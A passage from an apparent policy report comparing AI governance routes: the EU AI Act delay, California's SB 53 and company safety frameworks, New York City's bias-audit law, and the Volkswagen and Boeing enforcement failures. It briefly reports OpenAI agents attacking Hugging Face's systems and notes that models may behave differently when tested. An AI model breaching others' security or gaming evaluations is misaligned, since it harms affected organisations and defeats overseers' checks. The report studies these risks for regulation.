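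The high-risk rules had enough political support to become law, but not enough to take effect on time without standards. Parliament and the Council agreed to the delay in only about seven months. Industry had good access to the Commission while it prepared its changes to digital law. Soares cites a count by Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, another campaign group, in which 69 percent of Commission meetings in 2025 were with business groups and 16 percent with non-governmental organisations. But lobbying can't be the whole explanation for the delay. Because the standards were missing, companies could not have known what compliance required, so a legislator could support the rules and still vote to delay them.

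The clearest failure was administrative. The Commission made the law depend on private organisations whose experts it could advise but not direct, and gave them far less time than they usually take. Several member states also had no authority ready to enforce the law. In Majone's terms, the high-risk duties were infeasible for August 2026 but may be feasible for December 2027. But if companies need a year to adapt to a standard, the remaining standards would have to appear by December 2026 for the first group of systems. The Commission can fill any gaps with guidance or its own specifications, but the specifications would need the same measurable requirements that JTC 21 has struggled to write.

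## Company safety frameworks turned into legal duties

In Europe, a committee had to write the detailed rules for high-risk AI, and most were still unfinished in late 2026. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes how California, New York and Illinois instead built their laws for frontier models around transparency, incident reports and the safety frameworks that developers had begun to write before any law required them.

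A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when it finds them. Most frameworks use capability thresholds. Anthropic published its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. OpenAI followed that December and Google DeepMind in May 2024.

### The Seoul commitments

Governments then asked other companies to do the same. On 21 May 2024, the UK and South Korean governments announced at their joint summit in Seoul that 16 companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The companies included American developers, Zhipu.ai from China and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates.

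Each company promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in France in February 2025. Under *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (reproduced by AGORA, 2024), the framework should set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable, explain how the company chose them, and describe what it would do if a model reached one. "In the extreme", a company would not develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below the threshold.

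Companies could accept the commitments fairly easily because each would choose its own thresholds. They were supposed to take advice from trusted outsiders, including their governments where appropriate, but nobody had to approve the thresholds. A company could also change its approach if it published its reasons, and the commitments set no penalty for breaking them.

Twelve companies later published frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) lists six others that had promised a framework but not published one, including Mistral AI and Zhipu. Alibaba and DeepSeek had neither signed the commitments nor published a framework.

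### What SB 53 requires

California's SB 53 has made the central promise a legal duty since January 1, 2026. These are its main provisions, numbered as in AGORA's copy of the Act:

| Section | Requirement | Who must comply |
|---|---|---|
| 22757.12(a) | Write, publish and follow a safety framework | Large developers |
| 22757.12(b) | Review the framework every year, and publish any material change with a justification within 30 days | Large developers |
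| 22757.12(c) | Publish a transparency report by the time a new model comes out | All frontier developers; large ones must add summaries of their risk assessments and of outside evaluators' involvement |
| 22757.12(d) | Send the state a summary of risks from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses | Large developers |
| 22757.12(e) | Make no materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk | All frontier developers |
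| 22757.12(f) | Describe and justify anything blacked out of a published document, and keep the full text for five years | All frontier developers |
| 22757.13 | Report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | All frontier developers |
| 22757.14 | Recommend each year whether to update the Act's definitions | California's Department of Technology |
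| 22757.15 | Pay up to $1 million for each violation | Large developers |
| Labor Code 1107.1 | Do not retaliate against safety staff who report a danger or a breach | All frontier developers |

The framework must describe how the developer approaches ten matters. They include capability thresholds, safeguards, pre-release review, protection of unreleased model parameters from theft, internal governance, the use of outside assessors and the risks of the developer using its own models internally.

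The Act sets no minimum for any of these. For example, a developer must describe its approach to using outside assessors, but that could be to use them only when it sees fit. The legal force comes mainly from section 22757.15, under which a large developer can be fined for failing to follow its own framework.

Penalties for breaking a framework give developers a reason to promise less. Suppose a company commits in its framework to test each of its ten models every three months. That makes 40 tests a year, and if the company misses two, it might owe up to $2 million. If it writes only that it "may" run such tests, it can skip all 40 without breaking a promise. Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation of a framework is still legally unclear, and vague wording would make one harder to prove.

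The whistleblower rules partly make up for this, because safety staff are probably the most likely to know that a promised test never took place. If an employee shows that reporting a danger contributed to their dismissal, the developer must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

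*California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that SB 53 did not cover the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, and that Scott Wiener, the senator who wrote the Act, considers the omission a mistake. OpenAI, whose agents carried out the attack, has since asked the state to require monitoring of models during training and testing for conduct that could bypass another company's security and expose its confidential information, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. Any developer could voluntarily add this monitoring to its own framework, but only an amendment would bind its competitors too.

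### Grading the frameworks

A law that makes companies follow their own frameworks can require only what those frameworks contain. Stelling and colleagues, working at SaferAI, graded all twelve frameworks. They derived 65 weighted criteria from a 2025 paper by Siméon Campos and others, which adapts risk management from industries such as aviation, nuclear power and banking to frontier AI. The criteria fall into four groups, and each has a checklist. One criterion is whether the company has stated the maximum risk it will accept, for example as a number of deaths for biological risks.

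Scores ran from 0 percent, if the framework did not mention the practice, to 100 percent for an exemplary treatment. A company scored lower for saying it "may" do something than for committing to do it. One researcher scored three of the groups, a second scored governance, and two more reviewed the results.

Anthropic came first with 34 percent, just ahead of OpenAI with 33, and Cohere came last with 8. The last column below shows what a company would score if it copied the best provision that any company had adopted on each criterion:

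| Group of criteria | Median | Highest score | Best provisions combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | 16% | 32% (OpenAI) | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 28% (OpenAI) | 39% |
| Risk treatment | 21% | 41% (Anthropic) | 54% |
| Risk governance | 20% | 49% (Anthropic) | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 34% (Anthropic) | 54% |

Companies did best at describing how they decide whether to release a model, where ten of the twelve scored at least 50 percent. Several other practices were almost entirely missing:

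- No company promised to let outside evaluators report their findings without interference.
- No company stated how much risk it would accept in terms of both probability and severity.
- Nine companies had no process for finding kinds of risk that they had not already listed, and the other three scored 10 percent at most.
- No company scored above 10 percent on setting a measurable target for its safeguards against misuse, such as the share of attacks they must withstand.
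- The median score for measures against loss of control was 6 percent.
- Seven companies did not mention internal audits.

The scores are low partly because the criteria are demanding. Stelling and colleagues call them aspirational, since the older industries had decades to develop these practices. SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third with 24 percent.

The ranking depends heavily on giving the four groups equal weight. Without the governance scores, OpenAI would overtake Anthropic, and G42 would fall from third to fifth. Another project, AI Lab Watch, gave Google DeepMind 20 percent and Meta 5 percent, whereas Stelling and colleagues put Meta slightly ahead. The two results don't contradict each other, because AI Lab Watch considered a company's wider safety work. But a regulator could not treat either as a settled measure of safety.

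A good document also doesn't guarantee good practice. xAI promised in its framework to share test results, but it released its Grok 4 model without the usual report on them. Conversely, a careful company with a short framework would score badly.

The combined score of 54 percent is some evidence that companies could promise much more, since at least one company had accepted each provision counted in it. But companies outside the five leading developers wrote the best provisions on 16 of the 65 criteria, and a company can easily promise strict safeguards for a capability that its models may never have.

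### The 2024 rubric

An earlier proposal, *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga et al., 2024), shows how hard this kind of grading is. It suggests seven criteria, each graded from A to F. Credibility and robustness concern whether a framework would keep risk acceptable if the company followed it. Feasibility, compliance and staff empowerment concern whether the company will follow it, while transparency and external scrutiny concern whether outsiders can tell.

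They suggested that experts could do the grading through surveys, Delphi studies or audits, but illustrated the rubric only with hypothetical frameworks. They also listed six weaknesses:

- It does not tell a company which commitments to make.
- The criteria are hard to measure objectively.
- Graders need scarce expertise in AI safety.
- The list of criteria is probably incomplete.
- Neighbouring grades are hard to tell apart.
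- All seven criteria count equally, although some matter more.

The last weakness is serious because a framework could earn an A for feasibility by committing the company to almost nothing. Alaga and colleagues advised against a single overall grade partly because good grades on other criteria can't make up for failing on credibility and robustness.

Stelling and colleagues dealt with some of these problems by weighting their criteria and suggesting specific improvements for each company. They still had to rely on judgement, for example when deciding whether a company had addressed a practice "partially" (25 percent) or "moderately" (50 percent). Their criteria also measure whether a company has committed to a process, not how good the process is, so a company could score well with a capability threshold that is far too high.

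### When the author of the rule can change it

xAI's draft framework of February 2025 contained specific capability thresholds. In July the company released Grok 4, whose results on hacking tests exceeded them. The final framework, published in August, had no such thresholds. This doesn't prove that xAI removed them because of Grok 4, but the company gave no clear justification, so outsiders could not rule it out.

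Google DeepMind also made its framework less precise. One threshold had referred to AI that substantially accelerates AI research, for example to twice the rate of 2020 to 2024, but the next version referred only to "historical rates". The new version also allowed the company to justify a release by showing that its model added little to the risk from competitors' models. Several companies have clauses like this, and together they could lower everyone's standards, because each developer that weakens its safeguards gives the others a reason to do the same.

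The most disputed change was Anthropic's. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that the old policy set out the safeguards Anthropic would need at each capability level to keep risk acceptable, and committed the company to pause if it did not have them. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording, which "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models". Version 3.0, released on 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

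According to PC Gamer, Anthropic mainly argued that a pause by one company is largely pointless while the others keep going. If a developer with strong safeguards stops for a year, the most capable models may come from developers with weaker safeguards. Anthropic (2026) also wrote that it had learned about the policy's benefits and shortcomings over more than two years, and that new measures would make its decisions more transparent and accountable.

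The argument about competitors is reasonable, but it applied just as well when Anthropic made the commitment. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an Anthropic employee writing in a personal capacity pointed out that the company could always revise the policy, and that earlier versions warned it might if other developers did not make similar commitments. The employee conceded that people could easily have thought the promise was binding, and held Anthropic responsible for that. A critic commented on the post that Anthropic staff had told him more than a dozen times that the policy was binding.

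thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objected that Anthropic had basically given up on hard commitments and would now release a model whenever it found its own arguments for doing so reasonable. He still preferred an open change to quietly breaking the promise later. Stelling and colleagues also credited Anthropic with explaining its reasons at length, unlike xAI and Google DeepMind. Their grades predate the change, so Anthropic's 34 percent includes credit for the pause commitment.

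SB 53 would not have prevented any of these changes. It requires a developer to publish a justification, but the justification does not have to convince anyone. The 30-day limit also seems to let a company weaken its framework, release a model the next day and explain the change four weeks later. A law could close that gap by requiring a delay between publishing a weaker framework and putting it into effect, and by applying the weaker framework only to models whose training had not yet begun.

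SB 53 may not have covered the pause commitment in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. In December 2025, just before the Act took effect, the company published a separate and less comprehensive Frontier Compliance Framework. If that is the document it must legally follow, the Responsible Scaling Policy remained a voluntary promise. Other developers could do the same and keep their more ambitious commitments out of the document that the state can enforce.

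### The case for building on company frameworks

The best argument for making company safety frameworks legally binding is that somebody already knows how to do what the rule requires. A company that has tested its models under its own framework for a year can hardly claim that such testing is impossible. Regulators can also cite one developer's practice as evidence against a competitor who calls it impractical.

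Company frameworks can also change quickly. Anthropic published the third version of its framework 29 months after the first, which is less time than Europe's committee took to produce a single standard. If a new test becomes useless within a year, a developer can replace it without waiting for a legislature.

The companies are also more willing to accept rules of this kind. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in September 2025, and La Nación's *Artificial Intelligence Act* reports that the company approved of an approach based on disclosure instead of detailed technical requirements. Anthropic would have preferred a federal law but did not expect AI development to pause until one passed.

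However, eight of the twelve companies scored 10 percent or less on numerical capability thresholds, and many used phrases such as "meaningful uplift" without defining them. Because each company also chooses its own tests, two developers with equally dangerous models could reach opposite conclusions about whether their thresholds apply. SB 53 does not require anyone outside the company to check its conclusion. Wiener predicted in February 2026 that audits could return under California's next governor, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026).

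There is also little evidence that frameworks make models safer. The second International AI Safety Report, from February 2026, concluded that evidence on how well risk management measures work in practice remains limited. Years without a catastrophe would not prove that frameworks work, but researchers could study how often a framework led a company to delay a release or strengthen a safeguard.

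### Judging the route on the three criteria

Turning company frameworks into legal duties is weakest on technical soundness. An inspector can check whether a company kept a promise to test a model every three months, but not a promise to keep risk "acceptable". Even full compliance shows only that the company did what it chose to promise. Legislators could make the duties sounder without writing the tests themselves, by requiring companies to define every threshold by a measurable result and to cover the practices now missing from their frameworks.

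The main strength of this approach is that it is politically acceptable. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) records that the state's Senate passed a version of the bill by 37 votes to 0. Two other large states have since adopted similar laws. But companies have accepted a duty whose content they control, and they might not support a law that fixed the thresholds for them. OpenAI's request for stronger monitoring, however, suggests that at least one company would accept some additions.

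Whether the state can administer these duties depends on what it tries to check. The twelve frameworks totaled little more than 100 pages, so one official could read them all in a few days and see which of the ten required matters each left out. Checking whether a company followed its framework is harder because it requires internal records, which SB 53 gives no agency a routine power to demand. The Attorney General could seek them in a lawsuit, but would first need a reason to suspect a breach, most likely from an employee or an incident.

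## New York City's bias audit law

The laws on frontier developers are too new to show how their requirements work in practice, but New York City's Local Law 144 has required yearly audits of hiring software since July 2023. Researchers have counted the audit reports, analysed their contents and interviewed auditors, and the state has examined how the city enforced the law. Hiring software poses very different risks from a frontier model, but the law has the same main parts as the frontier laws: a condition that triggers its duties, an independent audit, a public summary and an agency that can seek fines.

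### What employers have to do

The law covers "automated employment decision tools", programs that use machine learning or similar methods to score, rank or classify applicants for jobs or promotions. An employer may use one for a job in the city only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias by sex and race within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the audit on its website and tell applicants that it uses the tool. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) gives the maximum penalty as $1,500 per violation per day. That comes to $547,500 for one violation that lasts a year, but *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024) points out that the law doesn't specify whether to count violations by tool, by applicant or by job advertisement.

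The law covers a tool only if it replaces human judgement or "substantially assists" it. Under the city's rules, this means the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached in another way. Suppose two employers buy the same program for ranking CVs. The first gives the ranking 40 percent of the weight, and an interview and references 30 percent each. The second gives the interview 40 percent and the ranking 30 percent. Only the first employer needs an audit, and an applicant has no way to tell the two apart.

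The main figure in an audit is the impact ratio, which is the selection rate of one group divided by that of the group selected most often. If 100 men and 100 women apply and the tool advances 50 men and 45 women, the selection rates are 0.50 and 0.45. The impact ratio for women is

0.45 / 0.50 = 0.9.

For tools that give scores, the auditor uses the share of each group that scored above the median.

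American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, a rule of thumb known as the four-fifths rule. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. The city's guidance confirms that an audit has no pass or fail mark, according to Mondaq's *NYC Releases Automated Employment Decision Tools FAQs Addressing Certain Lingering Questions*. An employer could publish a ratio of 0.4 and keep using the tool without breaking this law, although other discrimination laws would still apply. The drafters expected publicity to lead to better tools, because applicants could avoid employers with biased tools and employers would then demand better ones.

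### Why a missing report doesn't prove a breach

In autumn 2023, 155 student investigators at Cornell University spent up to 30 minutes on each of 391 employers, searching for the required documents as a job applicant might. Wright and colleagues, who organised the search, confirmed 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Only 11 employers had published both. The sample consisted largely of companies that hire Cornell graduates, and the students couldn't see notices that employers send only after someone applies. Some employers had no jobs open in the city at the time, but of the 267 that did, only 14 had published an audit.

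One might conclude that about 95 percent of the employers were breaking the law. Wright and colleagues argue that nobody outside the companies can know this, because employers decide for themselves whether the law covers their tools. They call the situation "null compliance": an investigator can't find evidence that an employer complied, but also can't show that it had to. They give seven possible explanations for a missing document, which have very different legal consequences:

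| Explanation | Is the employer breaking the law? |
|---|---|
| It doesn't use such a tool | No |
| It uses one but hasn't heard of the law | Yes, if the law covers the tool |
| It has decided that the law doesn't cover its tool | Only if it is wrong |
| It is still looking for an auditor | Yes, if it uses the tool in the meantime |
| It had an audit and kept the results private | Yes |
| It sends its notices by email or post | No |
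| It published the documents where applicants can't easily find them | Possibly, since the summary must be conspicuous |

The compliance rate is therefore unknown, because it depends on how many of the 391 employers used covered tools, which is also unknown. If 40 did, 18 reports would mean 45 percent of them complied. If 300 did, the rate would be 6 percent. Of the 26 employers that answered a follow-up email, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One employer said it used these tools elsewhere but not for jobs in New York City, so the law had changed its conduct in a way that a count of reports would not show.

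Employers also had a reason to keep bad results private, since a ratio below 0.8 could help a rejected applicant sue. Of the 386 ratios in the reports the students found, only 9 were below 0.8. Yet auditors interviewed for a companion study thought many, perhaps most, of the tools on the market would fall below that threshold. Several had clients who paid for an audit and then didn't publish it. This is good evidence of selective publication, though it doesn't show how common it was.

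The legal risk of publishing a low ratio has since shifted from federal to state law. The National Law Review's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use* explains that President Trump told federal agencies in April 2025 to give low priority to cases based on unequal outcomes. That December, New York State amended its human rights law to expressly allow such claims.

### What the published audits contain

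Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, collected every report they could find up to early November 2024. After hundreds of hours of searching they had 44 reports, which contained 116 separate audits. (Gerchick works for the American Civil Liberties Union, which campaigns on discrimination, but the team published its data and code for others to check.)

Three-quarters of the reports used historical data, meaning records of how the tool had treated real applicants. Another 16 percent used test data, which the rules allow when there are too few real records. Some of this data was useless for judging the tool. In one report, the auditor generated applicants' scores with a random number function, and another report used test data that gave every group the same selection rate.

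Historical data also had problems, because auditors may pool records from several employers that use the same tool. A report on one company's website may therefore contain few or none of that company's own decisions. Reports posted by JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington on tools from the vendor HireVue seemed to include results from the same underlying analyses, and none of them made this clear. Pooling matters because employers set different cut-off scores, and a tool that is fair at one cut-off can be unfair at another.

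The median calculation can hide the same problem. Suppose that 100 men and 100 women take an automated test and 50 of each group score above the median, so the published impact ratio is 1. The ratio would still be 1 if the employer interviewed only the top ten scorers and eight of them were men, even though women would then advance at a quarter of the rate that men do.

Missing information about applicants was the most common weakness. In 83 percent of the audits, the auditor didn't know the sex or race of some applicants and left them out. Suppose that in the earlier example, where the ratio for women was 0.9, another 50 applicants had not stated their sex. If all 50 were women and the tool rejected them all, the selection rate for women would be 45/150, or 0.30, and the ratio would be 0.6. If the tool advanced them all, the ratio would be about 1.27. The true ratio could be anywhere between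 these two figures, even though the published one is 0.9.

Gerchick and colleagues did this calculation for the audits that disclosed the number of missing applicants, and found that 70 percent of the ratios could have been below 0.8. They accept that the missing applicants probably don't all belong to one group. When they assumed instead that these applicants resembled the known ones, the share fell to 28 percent, so readers can conclude little from the reports alone.

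At least one ratio was below 0.8 in 53 percent of the audits. This can be consistent with the Cornell study's 9 low ratios out of 386 because each audit contains many ratios. If an audit had 30 ratios and each had an independent 2 percent chance of being low, about 45 percent of audits would include at least one low ratio. The results may also differ because Gerchick and colleagues had another year of reports.

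Auditors did not all use the same formula for the impact ratio. The ratio can't exceed 1 if the denominator is the highest selection rate, but 54 percent of the audits had at least one ratio above 1, mostly because auditors chose the comparison group in different ways. The researchers could match only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023 to a report from 2024, although a few employers may have published after the search ended.

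### What auditors said about the work

Groves, Metcalf and colleagues interviewed 16 auditors and other experts in the second half of 2023 for *Auditing Work* (2024). Most approved of the law's aims but didn't consider it an effective way to run audits.

Access to data was a major obstacle to the audits. The law makes the employer responsible for the audit, but the vendor that built the tool usually holds the data, and New York City has little power over vendors based elsewhere. One auditor described having to be aggressive with a vendor to get what the audit required. Others said confidentiality agreements were an obstacle.

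The rules also gave auditors a lot of freedom to choose which records to use. One auditor said that anyone acting in bad faith could easily pick rows of data that gave "stellar results". The rules forbid auditors to guess an applicant's race or sex, but auditors reported that people still guessed from names. One client had no data on sex and assumed that half of its applicants were women.

The interviewees also disagreed about auditor independence. Some thought an auditor could advise the client on how to fix its tool, while others thought this disqualified the auditor. In a few early cases, employers had another of their own departments do the audit.

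The loose definition of a covered tool was partly a result of lobbying. Groves and colleagues read the 46 comments in the city's last consultation and found that civil society groups wanted to remove the "substantially assist" condition because employers would use it to exempt themselves. Industry wanted to keep it, and the city did. (Some of the researchers had written comments for the civil society side, so they were not neutral observers, but the low number of reports is what their side had predicted.)

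### The State Comptroller's audit

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law, mainly by responding to complaints. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits state and local government, published a review of the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and concluded that the system was "ineffective".

The Comptroller's staff tested this by calling 311, the city's information line, with complaints about hiring tools. DLA Piper reports that 75 percent of the calls were misrouted and never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt write in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to complain to the employer accused of breaking the law. They work for DCI Consulting Group, which sells these bias audits and conducted the HireVue audits with duplicate results, so their firm would benefit if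 employers expected stricter enforcement.

The department had also reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations involving the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and how employers had published the results. When judging possible violations, the department did not use its formal workbook for such reviews or consult the city's technology office, although it could have done both.

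The department took the companies' names from lists that Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union had compiled of employers with published audits. Even a perfect review of these companies would have missed any employer that had ignored the law entirely.

The department replied that it had seen no evidence of widespread non-compliance, and that it relied on complaints because its resources were limited. But the number of complaints is a poor measure of the number of breaches. Suppose an unaudited tool rejects 1,000 people. If a tenth of them realise a program was involved, and a tenth of those know about the law and call 311, that makes ten calls. At the Comptroller's rate, only two or three of those calls would reach the department.

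Timko and Schmidt report that the department accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised clearer instructions for complaints, better tracking, technical advice from the city's technology office, and interviews and demonstrations of the tools. It declined to study why there were so few complaints or to set up a process for finding breaches without relying on complaints. It also refused to investigate every potential violation the Comptroller had found, though it said it might look at some.

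Wright and colleagues wrote in 2024 that the law gave the department no power to investigate proactively, but the Comptroller concluded that proactive enforcement was allowed. The department had already reviewed 32 companies from lists compiled by outsiders, so it could evidently do at least that much without a complaint.

### A more aggressive department in 2026

Sam Levine, who had run consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, became the department's commissioner in January 2026. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This In New York City* (2026) describes a much more active agency under him. The mayor planned to add 71 posts to a staff of 450. In September, Levine announced a research division of 36 data scientists, technologists and economists to help build cases, with an initial budget of $4 million. The same month, the department reached a $131.5 million settlement with DoorDash over delivery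 workers' pay.

These changes could significantly improve technical review, since the new division should be able to spot a random number function in an audit. The DoorDash case shows that the department can act against a large company. It is weaker evidence about hiring tools, because everyone knew that the delivery laws applied to DoorDash and the workers knew what they had been paid.

On October 1, the department and two other city agencies announced that a company that breaks the law can't escape responsibility by blaming an algorithm, according to The Legal 500's *New York City Broadens Its Consumer Protection And Antitrust Enforcement Agenda* (2026). But an employer can still argue that its algorithm didn't carry enough weight in the decision for Local Law 144 to apply.

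### Which of these failures could recur in frontier AI

New York's law failed because employers decided whether it covered them, the department waited for complaints, and its staff reviewed the audits badly. Fixing only one of these problems would have achieved little. Expert reviewers would still have seen only the audits that employers chose to publish, and a working telephone line would not have helped applicants who didn't know that a program had rejected them.

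Letting employers decide the law's scope was probably the most damaging of the three. Wright and colleagues would instead cover any system that turns applicants' data into a score or ranking, however the employer claims to use it. Frontier AI laws already come closer to this because they apply above thresholds of computation and revenue that only a handful of companies meet. If OpenAI published no safety framework, people would notice, and California officials would know that the law required one.

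Even if the state knows exactly which companies a law covers, null compliance could still affect duties that depend on a developer's own judgement. Under California's SB 53, for example, the developer is the first to decide whether an event counts as a reportable incident. If it reports nothing for a year, the state can't tell whether it had no incidents, misread the definition or hid something.

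A regulator can more easily avoid relying on complaints when it oversees ten developers instead of thousands of employers. The European AI Office, which can demand answers, could question every developer each quarter. California's agencies have no such routine power, so they will depend on tips and incident reports, much as New York's department depended on complaints. But a developer's safety staff would know far more about a breach than a rejected job applicant does.

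Frontier auditors should also find it easier to get data, because the legal duty falls on the company that built the model. But weak technical review could easily be a worse problem than it was in New York. The city's reviewers missed most of the potential violations in the documents they checked, even though the main calculation in those documents is simple division. Someone reviewing a frontier audit might have to judge whether the testers tried hard enough to draw out a dangerous capability, and experts disagree about how much effort is enough.

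Hiring specialists would not be enough, since New York had technical experts available and didn't consult them. A frontier regulator could require its staff to get a technical opinion before accepting an audit. It could also have a second team review the same audits independently, as the Comptroller did. Because there are so few developers, the second team could check every developer's audits each year.

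## Enforcement failures in cars, aircraft and medical implants

New York's hiring law let employers decide whether it covered them. By contrast, detailed rules clearly applied to the products of Volkswagen, Boeing and the French implant maker Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), but the products passed the required checks anyway. Volkswagen could predict the test, Boeing's own employees did much of the inspecting, and PIP's certifier reviewed documents without testing any implants.

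### Volkswagen's laboratory test

American law limited these diesel cars to 0.07 grams of nitrogen oxides per mile, or about 0.043 grams per kilometre. These gases irritate the lungs and help form smog. To check a car, a laboratory ran it on rollers through a sequence of speeds. Every car got the same sequence so that the results were comparable, and manufacturers knew it in advance.

The law also banned "defeat devices", which weaken a car's emissions controls outside the test. Volkswagen installed one in its software. The software detected a test from the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed, how long the engine had run and the air pressure, according to the Environmental Protection Agency's explanation quoted in Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*. A car tested on rollers, for example, can speed up and slow down for twenty minutes without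 anyone turning the wheel. The controls worked fully only during a test, and in normal driving the cars emitted up to 40 times the limit, according to EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*.

The discovery began with a small research contract. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a non-profit, asked West Virginia University to measure what European diesel cars sold in America emitted on the road. Thompson, Carder and colleagues (2014), in *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*, put portable instruments in three cars and drove them over five routes in California. Two of the cars also went through the official test at a state laboratory:

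| Car | Laboratory result (limit about 0.043 g/km) | Road result |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.022 g/km | 15 to 35 times the limit |
| B | 0.016 g/km | 5 to 20 times the limit |
| C | Not reported | Within the limit, except about 10 times over it on a hilly route |

Car A therefore emitted roughly 30 to 70 times as much per kilometre on the road as in the laboratory. The researchers had scanned the cars for faults and found none. They also began the road tests with warm engines, which normally lowers emissions, so cold starts couldn't explain the difference. Car C met the limit on four of the five routes, which suggests the standard was achievable in most ordinary driving.

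Thompson and colleagues didn't name the manufacturers and warned against generalising from three cars. WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) later identified the two high emitters as Volkswagens. California's regulators pursued the discrepancy, and in September 2015, 16 months after the report, the federal agency formally accused the company. Automotive Fleet's *VW, Audi Diesels Circumvented Clean-Air Regs* (2015) put the number of affected cars in the United States at about 482,000, the earliest from the 2009 model year. Volkswagen put the worldwide total at about 11 million. The harm to health is harder to measure, because nobody can trace one person's illness to one car's exhaust.

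Slides from West Virginia University (2019) put the contract's value at about $69,387, or 14 cents for each affected American car. They also credit "serendipity" with a major role. A regulator could easily have afforded the same test years earlier, but the official procedure didn't require it.

The Environmental Protection Agency soon told manufacturers that it would add tests to detect defeat devices, according to Vehicle Service Pros' *EPA sends Notice of Violation of the Clean Air Act to Volkswagen* (2015). European officials had begun preparing road tests before the scandal. ICCT (2014) analysed 97 road trips by 15 diesel cars, using data largely from members of the group drafting the European procedure. Since September 2017, new car models in the EU have had to pass a road test as well as a laboratory test, although at first they could emit up to 2.1 times the laboratory limit on the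 road.

### Tests that a developer can anticipate

If a standard for frontier AI names a fixed list of dangerous requests, developers know the test in advance, as Volkswagen did. Even a developer that doesn't intend to cheat might train its filter to block only those requests, because its engineers use the official list to measure their progress. An inspector can reduce the problem by keeping some requests secret and replacing them regularly.

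Surprise tests would help less with AI than with cars, because a model may learn to behave differently when tested without anyone programming it to. Volkswagen's engineers knew what their software did, so the threat of prosecution might have deterred them, but it can't deter an AI developer who doesn't know that a model behaves this way.

Road tests also worked because they measured the same gas in the same units, in the conditions where the harm occurred. Ordinary use of an AI model provides little evidence about the worst dangers, because hardly any users try to build a weapon. A developer could learn from real use how often its filter misses common hacking requests, but to learn the same about rarer misuse, it might have to find a few conversations among many millions.

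Large, consistent violations are also easier to detect than rare ones. When a car emits 15 times the limit on every trip, testing three cars is enough to justify an investigation, but an AI safeguard that fails once in 10,000 attempts could easily pass several thousand tests before anyone noticed a problem.

The last difference is how much access outside researchers have. They can obtain a car without its manufacturer's permission and drive it wherever they like. They can also test a public AI model, but usually only with its safeguards on, and the developer can close their account. If a developer uses a model only internally, they can't test it without the developer's permission.

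### The Boeing 737 MAX

Before an American manufacturer can sell a new airliner, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has to certify that the design meets its safety regulations. The agency delegates much of this work to "authorized representatives" employed by the manufacturer. Boeing paid its representatives, but they acted for the FAA when judging whether a system complied.

The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and their size and position made the aircraft less stable in some conditions. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which automatically pushed the nose down. Two sensors measured the angle at which the aircraft met the oncoming air, but MCAS used only one of them. If that sensor failed, the software could push the nose down unnecessarily.

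This happened on Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018 and on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019. The crashes killed all 346 people on board. The Lion Air aircraft had survived the same fault a day earlier because an off-duty pilot in the cockpit recognised the problem and told the crew which switches to use. The captain did not mention those switches in the maintenance log, so the next crew did not know about the remedy.

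The main congressional inquiry took 18 months and produced the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The committee's Democratic staff wrote it, so its criticism of Boeing and the FAA is not a bipartisan verdict, but it relies heavily on Boeing's own records. These show how little of what the company knew about MCAS reached the regulator:

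| Year | What happened at Boeing | What the FAA learned |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | A test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly in a simulator, and called the result "catastrophic" | The committee found no evidence that any of the four representatives who knew of this told the FAA |
| 2013 | Employees planned to present MCAS as part of an existing system, to avoid extra certification work and pilot training, and a representative agreed | The committee had no evidence that the representative told the FAA |
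| 2016 | A representative raised concerns about repeated activation and faulty sensor data | The representative did not tell the FAA |
| 2016 | Managers approved a more powerful version of MCAS, and hours later Boeing asked to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual | The FAA approved the removal, but the officials responsible learned of the redesign only after the first crash |

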